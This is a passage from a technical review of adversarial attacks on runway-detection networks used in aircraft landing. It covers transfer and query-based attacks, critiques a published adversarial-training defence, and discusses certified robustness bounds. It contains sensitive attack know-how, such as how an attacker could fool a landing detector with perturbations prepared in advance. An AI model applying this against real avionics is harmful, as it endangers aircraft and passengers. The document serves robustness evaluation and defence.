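The closest evidence on whether shared training data helps attacks transfer comes from other detectors. In *An Empirical Study on Cross-Data Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors* (2021), Staff, Zhang and colleagues used TOG to attack networks whose training sets overlapped to different degrees. According to *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024), the 2021 results suggest that attacks transfer better when two networks share more training data.

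Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, studied transfer with ship detectors. They retrained a large and a small version of each of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 on seven training sets: three public collections of ship images, each pair of these, and all three together. They merged all the ship types, so these detectors, like a runway detector, have a single class.

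The team then used each of the 42 networks to generate perturbed images and attacked all 42 with them, including the source network itself. This gave 1,764 attacks, of which 42 are white-box. All of them used TOG's false-object attack, with ten steps of size 2 and an ε of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The team measured how much of its clean mAP@50 each target lost, as a share.

YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 were the best substitutes, but their perturbations reduced the targets' mAP@50 by only about 11% on average, even with the white-box attacks included. The next table covers substitutes trained on a single collection. Its last column is calculated from the other two, using the fact that 108 of the 252 attacks in each row involve no shared data.

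| Substitute's training images | Average loss, all targets | No shared data | Some shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABOships-PLUS (mostly small ships) | 13.5% | 2.2% | 21.9% |
| SeaShips (mostly large ships) | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| SMD-Plus (mixed sizes) | 9.1% | 7.4% | 10.3% |

ABOships-PLUS substitutes did ten times as much damage to targets that shared their data, but part of this difference probably comes from the test images. Manasut and colleagues always perturbed the target's own validation images, so every target that shared ABOships-PLUS data was also tested on ABOships-PLUS images. Those images show small ships that blend into the background, and networks tested on them generally lost the most accuracy. This could also explain why SeaShips substitutes did slightly more damage to targets that did not share their data, since many of those targets were tested on ABOships-PLUS images.

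Substitutes trained on all three collections caused an average loss of 11.2%, compared with 9.4% for those trained on one. When substitute and target shared no ship images, training on two collections was no better than training on one, and the choice of YOLO version made no significant difference. More data may therefore help an attacker mainly because it is more likely to overlap with the target's data.

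These comparisons reuse the same 42 networks many times, so they are less certain than the number of attacks makes them look. Even the networks without shared ship images all started from weights trained on COCO. The weak transfer may be partly due to TOG itself. In the February 2026 comparison of everyday-object detectors, an attack that distorts internal features did almost as much damage to Faster R-CNN as to the YOLOv3 network it was computed on.

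### The price of a gradient estimate

Without a substitute, an attacker can estimate the gradient from the target's scores. The most direct method is the central difference. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount h and records the score f, then lowers the same value by h and records it again:

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is 1 at pixel value i and 0 everywhere else. Each value takes two queries. A 256×256 colour image has 196,608 values, so one full gradient estimate takes 393,216 queries. At 30 images a second, that is 3.6 hours, and ten steps of PGD would take a day and a half. One estimate for a 1024×1024 image takes 6,291,456 queries, or 58 hours.

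Rounding is another obstacle. *ZOO* sets h to 0.0001 on the 0–1 scale, about a fortieth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. In the worked example, even moving an average pixel value up and then down by a whole level changes the runway's confidence by less than 0.000001, so a detector that reports confidence to four decimal places returns the same number for both queries.

*ZOO* reduces the number of queries by updating a small batch of pixel values at a time, starting with those that seem most important. It also relies on the attack being able to succeed with a rough estimate of the gradient, just as FGSM needs only the signs of the gradient's components.

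Other attacks change every value at once. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) gives the estimate that many of them use:

g ≈ u · [f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ,

where u is a random Gaussian pattern and μ is a small number. One such estimate is almost all noise, so the attacker averages many. If the score responds linearly, the average of n estimates has a cosine similarity of about 1/√(1 + d/n) with the true gradient, where d is the number of pixel values. (A similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.) For a 256×256 image, it is 0.002 for one pattern and 0.07 for 1,000. A step along the second estimate therefore has about 7% of the effect of an equally long step along the true gradient, for about 0.25% of the queries that central differences need.

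An attacker can also search fewer dimensions. Changing each 8×8 block of a 256×256 image as a unit leaves 3,072 values, so central differences take only 6,144 queries. But a distant runway could fit inside one or two of those blocks, and the attacker could not then perturb its edges and markings separately.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, avoid estimating a gradient at all and use random search:

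1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour in each stripe randomly shifted by +ε or −ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position and, for each colour, set every change inside it to +ε or every change to −ε.
3. Query the network. Keep the square if the correct answer loses ground to the best wrong one, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with smaller squares until the answer changes or the queries run out.

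With a limit of 10,000 queries, the square initially covers 5% of the image, and its area then halves eight times. In a 256×256 image, its side shrinks from 57 pixels to 4.

Squares suit convolutional networks, which apply small square filters across the image. A 6×6 square contains 16 complete 3×3 filter positions, while a 3×12 strip with the same area contains only 10. Attacks on a ResNet-50 image classifier took 73 queries on average using squares with one sign per colour, compared with 401 using scattered pixels with independent signs. Rounding the scores should also hinder large squares less, because each query changes thousands of values.

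Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked three ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 photographs, with an ε of 0.05 on the 0–1 scale, or about 13 levels out of 255. The attack failed on 0.3% of images for Inception v3 and on none for ResNet-50 or VGG-16. Successful attacks took an average of 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. The median on VGG-16 was one query, so the starting stripes alone often caused a misclassification.

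Attacking a runway detector would probably take more queries than attacking an ImageNet classifier. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, and the attack succeeds if any wrong one scores highest, whereas a runway detector has no other label to switch to. Random squares would also rarely touch a distant runway. In a 1024×1024 image, the final squares are 14 pixels wide, and only about one in 1,800 would touch the 7×16-pixel runway from the earlier example. Changes to the surroundings can still affect the detector, but many queries would be wasted.

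Square Attack is also useful to someone who has the weights, because some networks have misleading gradients without being robust. On one adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, with an ℓ2 limit of 2.0, PGD left the accuracy at 59.8% even after 100 random restarts, while Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%. A team that has tested a runway network only with PGD should therefore also run a query attack.

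### When the system returns only a box

A classifier can return a score for every label, but a detector usually returns only the boxes that survive the confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression. In *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022) adapted four query attacks to this limited output, and Square Attack worked best. Their loss makes up for the missing scores by using the overlap (IoU) between boxes. The attack tries to reduce a box's IoU with the true box while the box's score is above a set cutoff, then tries to lower the score further once it is below the cutoff.

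IoU can guide the search even if the system reports no confidence. If one square reduces the IoU from 0.93 to 0.91, the attacker keeps that square and tries another. To compute the IoU, the attacker needs either the box predicted on the clean image or the true box. Rounding the predicted box to whole pixels would hide the smallest shifts.

Liang and colleagues then designed a faster attack that searches only the areas likely to contain objects and changes several rectangles per query. It also flips the signs within a rectangle, so that neighbouring parts of an object receive different changes. For a distant runway, focusing on the area around the predicted box would avoid most of the wasted squares.

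It is harder to create a false runway this way. *Steal Now and Attack Later* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that detectors discard low-confidence candidates before the user sees them. If a perturbation raises a road's confidence from 0.01 to 0.20 and the threshold is 0.25, the output stays the same and the attacker learns nothing. The paper's method pastes in objects that detectors already recognise, then reduces the changes until they fit within ε. For a false runway, the attacker could start by pasting a real runway onto a field.

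Some systems might report only whether they found a runway. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) describes attacks that see only the final label as much harder than those that see scores. The attacker can start with an image altered so heavily that the network misses the runway, then move it towards the original while the network still misses the runway. Ten rounds of halving the interval in which the answer changes are enough to locate the change to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images. The attacker then tries small random moves from that point to find a failure closer to the original.

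A landing system that returns a position gives an attacker more information, because the attacker can use the error in metres as a score. Theau and Ducoffe's global optimizer needed only that error to search over camera roll.

Query attacks are impractical against an aircraft in flight. At ten frames a second, 73 queries take 7.3 seconds. An airliner flying at 70 m/s covers about 510 m in that time, so the view changes throughout the search. The attacker would have to run the search in advance, on the ground, using a copy of the system.

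### Blur and noise

Some papers also use the term "black-box" for ordinary image corruptions. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) uses it for both corruptions and query attacks. Its main method, BlackCAtt, is a query attack that needs only a box and its label from the detector. It finds a minimal set of pixels that still produces the detection when all others are masked, then alters pixels in that set and uses the detector's responses to refine the change. In 62% of cases on COCO, the set extended outside the object's box, which suggests that an attacker might hide a runway partly by altering the ground beside it.

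When BlackCAtt was also given the confidence scores and combined with Square Attack, the share of the image that changed fell from 98.7% to 7.2%, with a similar success rate.

A preliminary test applied blur, noise, small shifts and brightness offsets, called "black-box perturbations", to the same pixel sets. Each change was tried once, without refinement. They removed 7.8% of a YOLO network's detections when applied inside the box and 3.3% outside it. For RT-DETR, a transformer detector, the figures were 0.10% and 0.07%.

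These low rates do not show that the detectors resist black-box attacks, because queries helped choose which pixels to change, but the changes did not adapt to the detector's responses. Blur or noise over a whole frame uses no information about the network, so it does not count as a black-box attack. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* uses "black-box" in another sense, to describe the simulator that its search method can work with.

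### Designing a runway transfer test

A runway test should avoid the main weakness of the ship study by keeping the target and its test images fixed and changing only the substitute. Five kinds of substitute would separate the main factors:

| Substitute | Architecture | Training airports | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained copy | same | same | same |
| Different network | different | same | same |
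| Different airports | same | disjoint | same |
| Different generator | same | same | different |
| Outsider's network | different | disjoint | different |

The retrained copy differs from the target only in its random starting weights and the order of its training images, so it shows how much less effective the attack is when the attacker lacks the target's exact weights. The outsider's network is the most realistic case for an attacker who has only public data.

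LARD 2.0 is well suited to this test because Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same approaches with five image sources. Its roughly 130 training airports could be split into two groups of about 65, one for each network, and the test images should come from airports in neither group. Researchers could also use the five published single-source networks to test the effect of the generator without new training. Using the X-Plane network as a substitute would require care, because a network that barely detects runways in another generator's images may also produce poor perturbations for them.

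Every attack should use the same ε values, for example 2, 4 and 8 on the 0–255 scale, and the same number of steps, loss and input size. The perturbed images should be rounded to whole levels. Testing random noise at each ε would show how much of the damage requires no substitute. The team should also report how well each perturbation works on the substitute used to create it, since one that fails there provides little evidence about transfer.

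Several networks of each kind, trained from different starting weights, would be more informative than thousands of extra images for a single pair. The results should include both recall and mAP for each distance segment.

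## What seven attacks did to runway networks on LARD

Li and colleagues ran seven attacks against runway networks trained on LARD, then tested whether a form of adversarial training could protect them. Without the defence, their network had an average error of 52.5% on attacked synthetic images and 59.1% on attacked real ones. With the full defence, the errors were 21.4% and 29.0%. This appears to be the only published study of pixel attacks on runway networks that covers both synthetic and real images. The figures are hard to interpret, however, because the researchers do not report the size of the perturbations or explain how they calculated the error.

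### Five clients and a network trained on roads

The study is mainly about federated learning, in which several organisations, called clients, each train a copy of one network on their own images and share only the changes to its weights. Airlines could improve a runway detector this way without handing over their footage.

Li and colleagues randomly assigned 2,800 of LARD's 14,433 synthetic training images to each of five clients and kept the remaining 433 for validation. They tested the combined network on LARD's 2,221 synthetic test images and 103 real ones. A random split gives every client nearly the same mix of runways, which is the easiest case for federated learning. Real operators fly to different airports, so their copies of the network would differ more.

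Every client started from ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer that divides an image into 16×16-pixel patches and relates each patch to the others. The team first trained it on 35,000 road images from tvtLANE, a lane-detection dataset, because lanes and runways have similar visual features. The team does not report the network's input size. At 224×224 pixels, a common size for this transformer, a runway 25 pixels wide in a LARD image would shrink to about 2 pixels.

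ViT-L/16 has 307.1 million weights, which is a lot to send between clients and a server. The team therefore froze them and added small scale-and-shift layers, which multiply each feature by a factor γ and add an offset β. Each client trains only γ, β and the network's output layer, about 1.5 million weights. The server then averages the trained values, weighting the five clients equally because they have the same number of images.

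The added layers do not slow down the finished network. If a frozen layer computes Wz + b, then scaling and shifting its output gives

γ(Wz + b) + β = (γW)z + (γb + β),

which is another layer of the same form. The team can therefore merge γ and β into the original weights after training.

### Pairing clean and attacked images

The defence itself, which Li and colleagues call adversarial feature learning, gives the network each training image together with an attacked copy. If xₙ and aₙ are the features of the clean and attacked versions of image n, the loss is

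L = (1/N) Σ ‖(γ_clean · xₙ + β_clean) − (γ_adv · aₙ + β_adv)‖².

Lowering this loss makes the network represent both versions in the same way, so that the perturbation has less effect on the output.

This cannot be the whole training loss, because it does not include the correct answer. It would be zero for every image if both γ values were zero and both β values were equal, and the network would then ignore the camera image. Li and colleagues mention cross-entropy as an example of a client's loss, but cross-entropy compares labels, and they evaluate the network on six continuous values. Anyone reproducing the work would have to guess the missing part.

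The defence also normalizes clean and attacked images separately. Batch normalization subtracts a mean from each feature and divides the result by a standard deviation. A trained network normally uses stored averages of these statistics from its training images. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (Awais, Shamshad and Bae, 2020) found that attacked images shift the features, so the stored statistics no longer match them. When the statistics were calculated from the test images instead, the extra vulnerability from batch normalization disappeared.

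Training on both kinds of image does not fully solve this, because one set of statistics has to describe two different distributions. In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) addressed this by removing the batch normalization layers. Li and colleagues kept batch normalization for clean images, but for attacked images they used random normalization aggregation (RNA), which switches randomly between types of normalization.

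Sending clean and attacked images through different layers works during training, when the team knows which images it has attacked. A camera frame in flight has no such label, and Li and colleagues do not explain what determines which layers the finished network uses. If they sent the attacked test images through the layers meant for attacked images, they gave the network information that a landing system would not have.

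### The seven attacks

Five of the seven attacks are FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and the Basic Iterative Method, which is iterated FGSM. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack changes the few pixel values that most affect the output. SSAH (Semantic Similarity Attack on High-Frequency Components) alters fine detail so that the network's internal features no longer resemble those of the clean image. Applying all seven to every test image produced 15,547 attacked synthetic images and 721 attacked real ones.

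Li and colleagues do not report ε, the number of steps or the attack loss. An error of 52.5% would be alarming at an ε of 1 on the 0–255 scale but unremarkable at 50. Some of the attacks also need adapting to this task. DeepFool, for example, stops when a classifier's label changes, so it needs a different stopping rule for a network that predicts continuous values.

It is also unclear whether the team computed new perturbations for each network. If they reused one set of attacked images, most of their comparisons would measure how well the attacks transfer, and a network could do well simply because it differed from the one used to make the images.

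The experiment does not test the threat that Li and colleagues emphasise in their introduction, an outsider slipping poisoned images into a client's training data. They themselves added the attacked images to the training data as part of the defence, and no client was malicious.

### Results with and without the defence

The team removed each component in turn and measured the average error under attack:

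| Clean and attacked pairs | Federated training | Scale-and-shift layers | Trainable weights (millions) | Synthetic error | Real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 307.1 | 52.5% | 59.1% |
| yes | no | no | 307.1 | 31.6% | 38.3% |
| no | yes | no | 1,535.5 | 44.2% | 50.7% |
| no | no | yes | 1.5 | 52.3% | 59.0% |
| no | yes | yes | 7.39 | 43.9% | 48.5% |
| yes | no | yes | 1.5 | 34.8% | 42.6% |
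| yes | yes | no | 1,535.5 | 21.5% | 29.5% |
| yes | yes | yes | 7.39 | 21.4% | 29.0% |

Training on pairs made by far the largest difference, lowering the synthetic error by 17.5 to 22.7 points depending on which other components were present. This is good evidence that adversarial training helps a runway network against attacks it was trained on.

The scale-and-shift layers had almost no effect on robustness and raised the synthetic error by 3.2 points when the team used them with pairs but without federated training. Their benefit is that the full method trains 7.39 million weights across the five clients instead of 1,535.5 million.

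Federated training lowered the synthetic error by 8.3 to 13.4 points. This is surprising because splitting a dataset among clients and averaging their networks does not usually beat training one network on all the images. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of features that different clients learn. A simpler explanation is that the non-federated network had only one client's 2,800 images, while the federated one had 14,000. The paper does not report how many images the non-federated network used.

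Their test of different numbers of clients fits this explanation. The error fell as the number of clients rose, then stayed fairly stable between five and seven. Five clients with 2,800 images each already use 97% of the training set, so a sixth or seventh would add almost no new images.

On clean images, the full method had an error of 19.5% on synthetic images and 26.3% on real ones, so the attacks raised its error by an average of only 1.9 and 2.7 points. These averages don't establish strong robustness, because averaging over seven attacks can hide one that works. If six attacks had no effect on the synthetic images and the seventh raised the error to 32.8%, the average would still be 21.4%. The same calculation for real images gives an error of 45.2% under the seventh attack. An attacker would use whichever method worked best, so the worst result for each image is more relevant than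 the average.

The undefended network has no result on clean images, so it is unclear how much of its 52.5% error the attacks caused. Eight other methods had errors of 22.8% to 29.5% on clean synthetic images. If the undefended network was about as accurate, the attacks roughly doubled its error. That is probably close, but it is an estimate based on different networks.

### What the error percentage measures

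Li and colleagues calculate the error by averaging the errors in six values that describe the aircraft's position and attitude: distance along the ground, vertical and lateral path angle, yaw, pitch and roll. This average is not a detection rate or an IoU. They show examples in which adversarial training improves the boxes drawn around runways, but they report no overlap scores for those boxes.

They also do not explain how they combine metres and degrees into one percentage. If they divide each error by the true value, small angles would dominate the result. Predicting a bank of 3° when the true bank is 1° would count as a 200% error. If they instead divide by the width of LARD's allowed range, which is 20° for bank, the same mistake would count as 10%.

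If the percentages are errors divided by the range, an error of 21.4% in every value would mean being wrong by about 1,160 m in distance and 4.3° in bank. A program that ignored the image and always answered with the middle of each range would have an average error of 25% if the true values were spread evenly, and less if they clustered near the middle, as most of LARD's do. The best network's clean error was 19.5%, so either it was barely better than a constant guess or the percentage means something else.

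An average over six values also does not show which values are wrong. A network with an error of 100% in distance and 5.7% in each of the other five values would score 21.4%, the same as a network with an error of 21.4% in all six. The first network would be useless for judging when to descend, but the second might only be inaccurate.

A more basic problem with the results on real images is that it is unclear where Li and colleagues got their true values, which makes it hard to give the errors much weight. According to Ducoffe and colleagues, LARD's real images come with the time left until landing, not the distance, and the source videos do not give the aircraft's position relative to the runway. The images also lack a description of the camera. With the runway's true coordinates and the camera's focal length, one could calculate the position from the four labelled corners, but Li and colleagues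 do not describe doing this.

### Attacked synthetic images against attacked real ones

Taken at face value, the results suggest that attacks did not hurt the defended network much more on real images than on synthetic ones:

| Full method | Synthetic | Real | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 19.5% | 26.3% | 6.8 points |
| Attacked images | 21.4% | 29.0% | 7.6 points |
| Relative increase under attack | 10% | 10% | |

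Nearly all the difference in error between real and synthetic images existed before the attack. The undefended network had a similar difference under attack, 6.6 points, and the difference ranged from 4.6 to 8.0 points across the eight versions in the ablation. Real images seem to add a fairly constant amount of error whether or not the network has a defence.

This is weak evidence that an attack test on synthetic images can replace one on real images. The 721 attacked real images are seven versions of the same 103, so they are not independent. If the error varies between images with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over 103 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The extra 0.8 points under attack could easily be due to chance, as could the half-point difference on real images between the full method and the version without scale-and-shift layers.

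### Comparing backbones under attack

Li and colleagues also repeated the attack test with eleven backbones, all pretrained on the road images and then fine-tuned by the clients:

| Backbone | Weights (millions) | Synthetic error | Real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 307.1 | 21.4% | 29.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.5 | 23.0% | 33.1% |
| ENet-B7 | 66.0 | 24.0% | 36.3% |
| ENet-B5 | 30.6 | 24.7% | 38.0% |
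| ENet-B3 | 12.0 | 25.8% | 39.1% |
| ViT-S/16 | 22.0 | 26.6% | 35.8% |
| WRN-101-2 | 126.8 | 28.0% | 35.6% |
| ResNet101 | 42.8 | 28.1% | 35.6% |
| ResNet50 | 25.6 | 28.5% | 36.8% |
| WRN-50-2 | 68.9 | 29.7% | 38.2% |
| VGG16 | 138.3 | 31.4% | 42.9% |

The three networks whose names begin with ViT are transformers, and the rest are convolutional. The table does not show whether transformers are harder to attack, because it omits clean errors, meaning errors on unattacked images. On synthetic images, ResNet50's attacked error is 7.1 points higher than ViT-L/16's. If its clean error was also about 7 points higher, the attacks raised both networks' errors by about the same amount. This is plausible, because the eight other methods, mostly much smaller networks, had clean errors of 22.8% to 29.5%, close to the range of attacked errors here.

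Size explains part of the ranking. Larger networks did better within the ViT and ENet families, and ViT-S/16 is only 1.9 points ahead of ResNet50, which has a similar number of weights. But VGG16, the second-largest network, had the highest error.

The team may also have fine-tuned the convolutional networks differently, since the paper's table lists scale-and-shift weights only for the transformers.

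The ranking also changes on real images. ENet-B3 beat ResNet50 by 2.7 points on attacked synthetic images but was 2.3 points worse on attacked real ones. All three ENets had an unusually large 12 to 13 point difference between real and synthetic images, compared with 7.6 for ViT-L/16. Choosing a backbone from the synthetic results alone could therefore lead to worse performance on real images.

### Comparing types of normalization

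The team tried five types of normalization for clean images with the same five for attacked images. Layer, instance and group normalization calculate their statistics from the image being processed, each over a different set of features, so they do not depend on stored averages. These are the errors over all attacked images, synthetic and real together:

| Attacked images use | Clean: batch | Clean: layer | Clean: instance | Clean: group | Clean: RNA |
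|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 27.5% | 32.6% | 35.9% | 30.4% | 25.8% |
| Layer | 31.9% | 34.7% | 41.2% | 29.8% | 29.5% |
| Instance | 38.2% | 40.6% | 40.5% | 35.7% | 34.2% |
| Group | 36.8% | 31.2% | 30.7% | 29.1% | 33.9% |
| RNA | 23.4% | 33.3% | 29.8% | 31.8% | 25.9% |

The chosen combination, batch normalization for clean images and RNA for attacked ones, had the lowest error. But when clean images used layer or group normalization, group normalization worked better than RNA for attacked images. The team apparently chose the combination by comparing all 25 results on the test images, even though it had set aside 433 images for validation. The lowest of 25 noisy error scores tends to understate the error on new images.

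The winning score also does not match the main result. Averaging the full method's errors over the 15,547 synthetic and 721 real attacked images gives 21.7%, not 23.4%. The 1.7-point difference is unexplained and nearly as large as the damage the attacks supposedly did to the full method on synthetic images.

### How random normalization can mislead an attack

The same seven attack algorithms produced both the training and test images, so the network could have learned what those perturbations look like. The test does not show how it would handle a different kind of attack. Work on everyday-object detectors gives reason for caution, because the YOLOv3 that Winter and colleagues fine-tuned against one attack was less robust to another.

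It also matters when Li and colleagues generated the attacked training images. Standard adversarial training recomputes the perturbations using the network's current weights, so they change as the network learns to resist earlier ones. If the team computed them only once, before fine-tuning, the network only had to learn to ignore a fixed set of perturbations, and a new attack on the fine-tuned network might find others.

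RNA complicates the test further because Dong, Chen and colleagues designed it to make white-box attacks behave like transfer attacks (*Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*). Each normalization layer holds several types of normalization and picks one at random every time the network runs. With two types in each of 20 layers, the network has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible paths. An attacker who has all the weights computes a gradient on one path, but the network then processes the image on another.

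Dong and colleagues tested this on classifiers of small everyday photographs, not runways. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 with each type of normalization, and the per-pixel attacks had an ε of 8/255 on the 0–1 scale:

| Attack | Accuracy with batch normalization | Accuracy with RNA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 52.2% | 60.7% |
| AutoAttack | 47.7% | 65.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 78.5% | 84.5% |
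| DeepFool | 0.4% | 76.7% |

The large apparent improvement against DeepFool probably comes from the way the attack works. DeepFool stops just after the network's answer changes. When the network runs again on a different path, the boundary between answers has moved slightly, and the small perturbation is no longer enough to change the answer. An attacker could overcome this by making the perturbation slightly larger. DeepFool is one of the seven attacks in the runway study, so it may have lowered the average error without the network being any harder to attack.

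The AutoAttack results are a clearer warning that something was likely interfering with the attack on RNA. AutoAttack combines several attacks, which Theau and Ducoffe list as a self-adjusting version of PGD, a boundary-finding attack called FAB, and Square Attack. It should normally do at least as much damage as plain PGD. It did so against batch normalization, but it did less damage than PGD against RNA.

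Some of RNA's robustness may still be real. Its accuracy under PGD fell to 24.9% when Dong and colleagues raised ε to 20/255, so PGD was still finding useful directions. But increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 only lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 59.9%. The network may be robust, or the attack may keep getting stuck, and it isn't possible to tell which from these numbers alone.

### What happened to earlier random defences

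Randomised defences have often looked effective at first. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Combined with adversarial training, their method came second among 107 teams in a 2017 defence competition, while adversarial training alone ranked 56th.

It did not last. The standard way to attack a random network is to average the gradient over many random draws θ₁ to θₘ:

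g = (1/m) Σ ∇L(f_θⱼ(x′), y).

Here f_θⱼ is the network with the j-th random draw, and y is the correct answer. The averaged gradient points in a direction that harms the network's prediction on most draws. This method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), broke the resizing defence on 100% of images.

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues then found that the attack often worked without the averaging. They repeated published attacks on five random defences with one draw per step, adjusting the number and size of the steps. The attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images, and broke the resizing defence in 200 steps. Because each step uses a new random draw, a long series of small steps already averages over the randomness.

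They also describe a trade-off that matters for a landing system. A random defence works by making the network's answers vary, but a useful network has to give steady answers. Their simplest example has a single input value, drawn from a normal distribution centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier looks only at its sign. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1. Using their formulas with a noise variance of 1 and an attack that can shift the input by 0.5 gives these results:

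| Classifier | Correct on clean inputs | Still correct under attack, as a share of clean successes | Correct under attack, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| Random noise added | 71% | 86% | 61% |
| Noise added, classifier retrained | 76% | 84% | 64% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84% | 82% | 69% |

The noise appears to improve robustness when measured only on inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, but it makes the classifier worse when all inputs are counted. Retraining and voting restore clean accuracy but remove the apparent protection.

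A runway network with RNA has a similar problem. If its position estimate changes noticeably each time it processes the same frame, the autopilot gets a noisy signal, but if the estimate barely changes, a perturbation that works on one path may well work on the others. The comparison is not exact. Most of the defences that Gao and colleagues broke alter the input image, while RNA changes the inside of the network, and Dong and colleagues found that perturbations transferred poorly between paths. The similarity is still a good reason not to trust RNA until someone has attacked it with averaged gradients.

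### What an adaptive test would do

An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence it faces. For the network of Li and colleagues, it would need several changes to the original test:

1. Compute the perturbations on the finished network, at stated values of ε, and use the error in the aircraft's position as the loss.
2. Average each gradient over many random paths, and keep increasing the number of paths and steps until the error stops rising.
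3. Find out how the network chooses between its two kinds of normalization. If a separate program makes that choice, the attack has to fool it too.
4. Run the network several times on each attacked image, since one lucky path could hide a failure.
5. Keep the worst result for each image over all the attacks, including some that the training did not use.

With 100 steps and 20 paths per step, this takes 2,000 gradient calculations per image, or about 4.6 million for all 2,324 LARD test images. A random subset of a few hundred images would be a sensible start.

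The test should also include Square Attack and random noise at the same ε, in case the gradient search fails as it did for Theau and Ducoffe. Raising ε further is another useful check. Once ε is large enough for the attacker to turn every image the same flat grey, the error should be as high as for a network that receives no information from the image. If the error stays low, the attack is not working properly.

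It would also help to train on six of the attacks and test on the seventh, leaving out each attack in turn. Adding pairs to the federated network produced the drop from 43.9% to 21.4%, and this test would show how much of that drop depends on having seen the same attack before.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The later studies by Lébé and colleagues and by Theau and Ducoffe used other networks and did not test this defence. The paper leaves out ε, the attack loss and the full training loss, so the experiment cannot be replicated exactly from the paper alone. The easiest missing result to obtain is the undefended network's error on clean images, which requires only one pass over the test images. It would show how much of the 52.5% error the attacks caused.

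## Proved limits on how far a perturbation can move the runway box

A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust, because an attack tries only a tiny fraction of the images that ε permits. If every value in a 256×256 colour image can rise by one level out of 255, fall by one or stay the same, there are 3^196,608 possible images, and 40 steps of PGD try only 40 of them, however well the gradient guides the search. *Introducing DECOMON* (Ducoffe, 2025), a talk about an open-source verification library from Airbus, treats attacks as a way to test a robustness property and distinguishes the counterexamples they find from those they miss.

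A certified bound covers the whole set of permitted images at once. A program called a verifier computes a region that must contain every output the network could give for those images. If every output in the region is acceptable, no attack within the limit can succeed, known or unknown. The region usually also contains outputs that no permitted image produces, so a verifier can fail to certify a robust network.

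Each image has a largest ε that the network tolerates. A successful attack proves that this value is below the ε used in the attack, and a certificate proves that it is at least the certified ε.

### Bounding the box coordinates

Cohen and colleagues certified a small convolutional network that returns the four coordinates of a single runway box. They first calculated an interval for each coordinate over all permitted images, then found the lowest IoU that any box within those intervals could have. A later version of their paper appeared in 2025 as *VerifIoU*.

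The simplest way to get the intervals is interval bound propagation, which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used to train networks with provable robustness. Suppose a layer computes Wx + b, and each input lies within a distance r of its central value m. Each output then lies within

|W|r of Wm + b,

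where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, simply acts on both ends of each interval. The verifier repeats this for every layer until it reaches the box coordinates.

The intervals grow too wide because interval propagation treats neurons as independent even when they depend on the same pixels. Suppose one neuron computes 3x, another computes 2x, and the output is their difference. If x lies between 0.49 and 0.51, so does the output. Interval propagation gives 1.47 to 1.53 for the first neuron and 0.98 to 1.02 for the second, so the computed difference ranges from 0.45 to 0.55, five times as wide as the true range. The excess compounds with depth, and in tests by Cohen and colleagues, plain interval propagation certified no boxes.

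CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids much of this by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. It substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until the output depends directly on the pixels, where 3x − 2x becomes x. Some looseness remains at each ReLU whose input z can be either negative or positive. If z lies between l and u, the upper line is

u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, this line has a height of 0.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. CROWN-IBP requires less computation than CROWN because it uses interval propagation for the inner layers and CROWN only for the final bounds.

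### The lowest IoU within the intervals

Suppose the true runway box is 20 pixels wide and 8 high, and the verifier has shown that each predicted coordinate stays within 1 pixel of the true one. The predicted box is then 18 to 22 pixels wide and 6 to 10 high, with an area A between 108 and 220. Its overlap I with the true box lies between 108 and 160. If G is the true area, 160, the definition is

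IoU = I / (A + G − I).

Naive interval arithmetic treats A and I as independent. To get the lowest possible value, it puts the smallest overlap on top and makes the union as large as it can:

lowest IoU ≥ I_min / (A_max + G − I_min) = 108 / (220 + 160 − 108) = 0.40.

No box has both of these values. A predicted box with an area of 220 has grown on every side, so it covers the whole true box and has an overlap of 160.

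The exact method of Cohen and colleagues uses the way IoU responds to a single edge. As a predicted edge moves towards the true edge, IoU rises, and once it has passed the true edge, IoU falls. The lowest value over an interval must therefore be at one of its ends. With four coordinates, the verifier only has to check 16 boxes, including these:

| Predicted box | Area | Overlap | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
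| Every edge 1 pixel inwards | 108 | 108 | 0.68 |
| Whole box 1 pixel right and 1 down | 160 | 133 | 0.71 |
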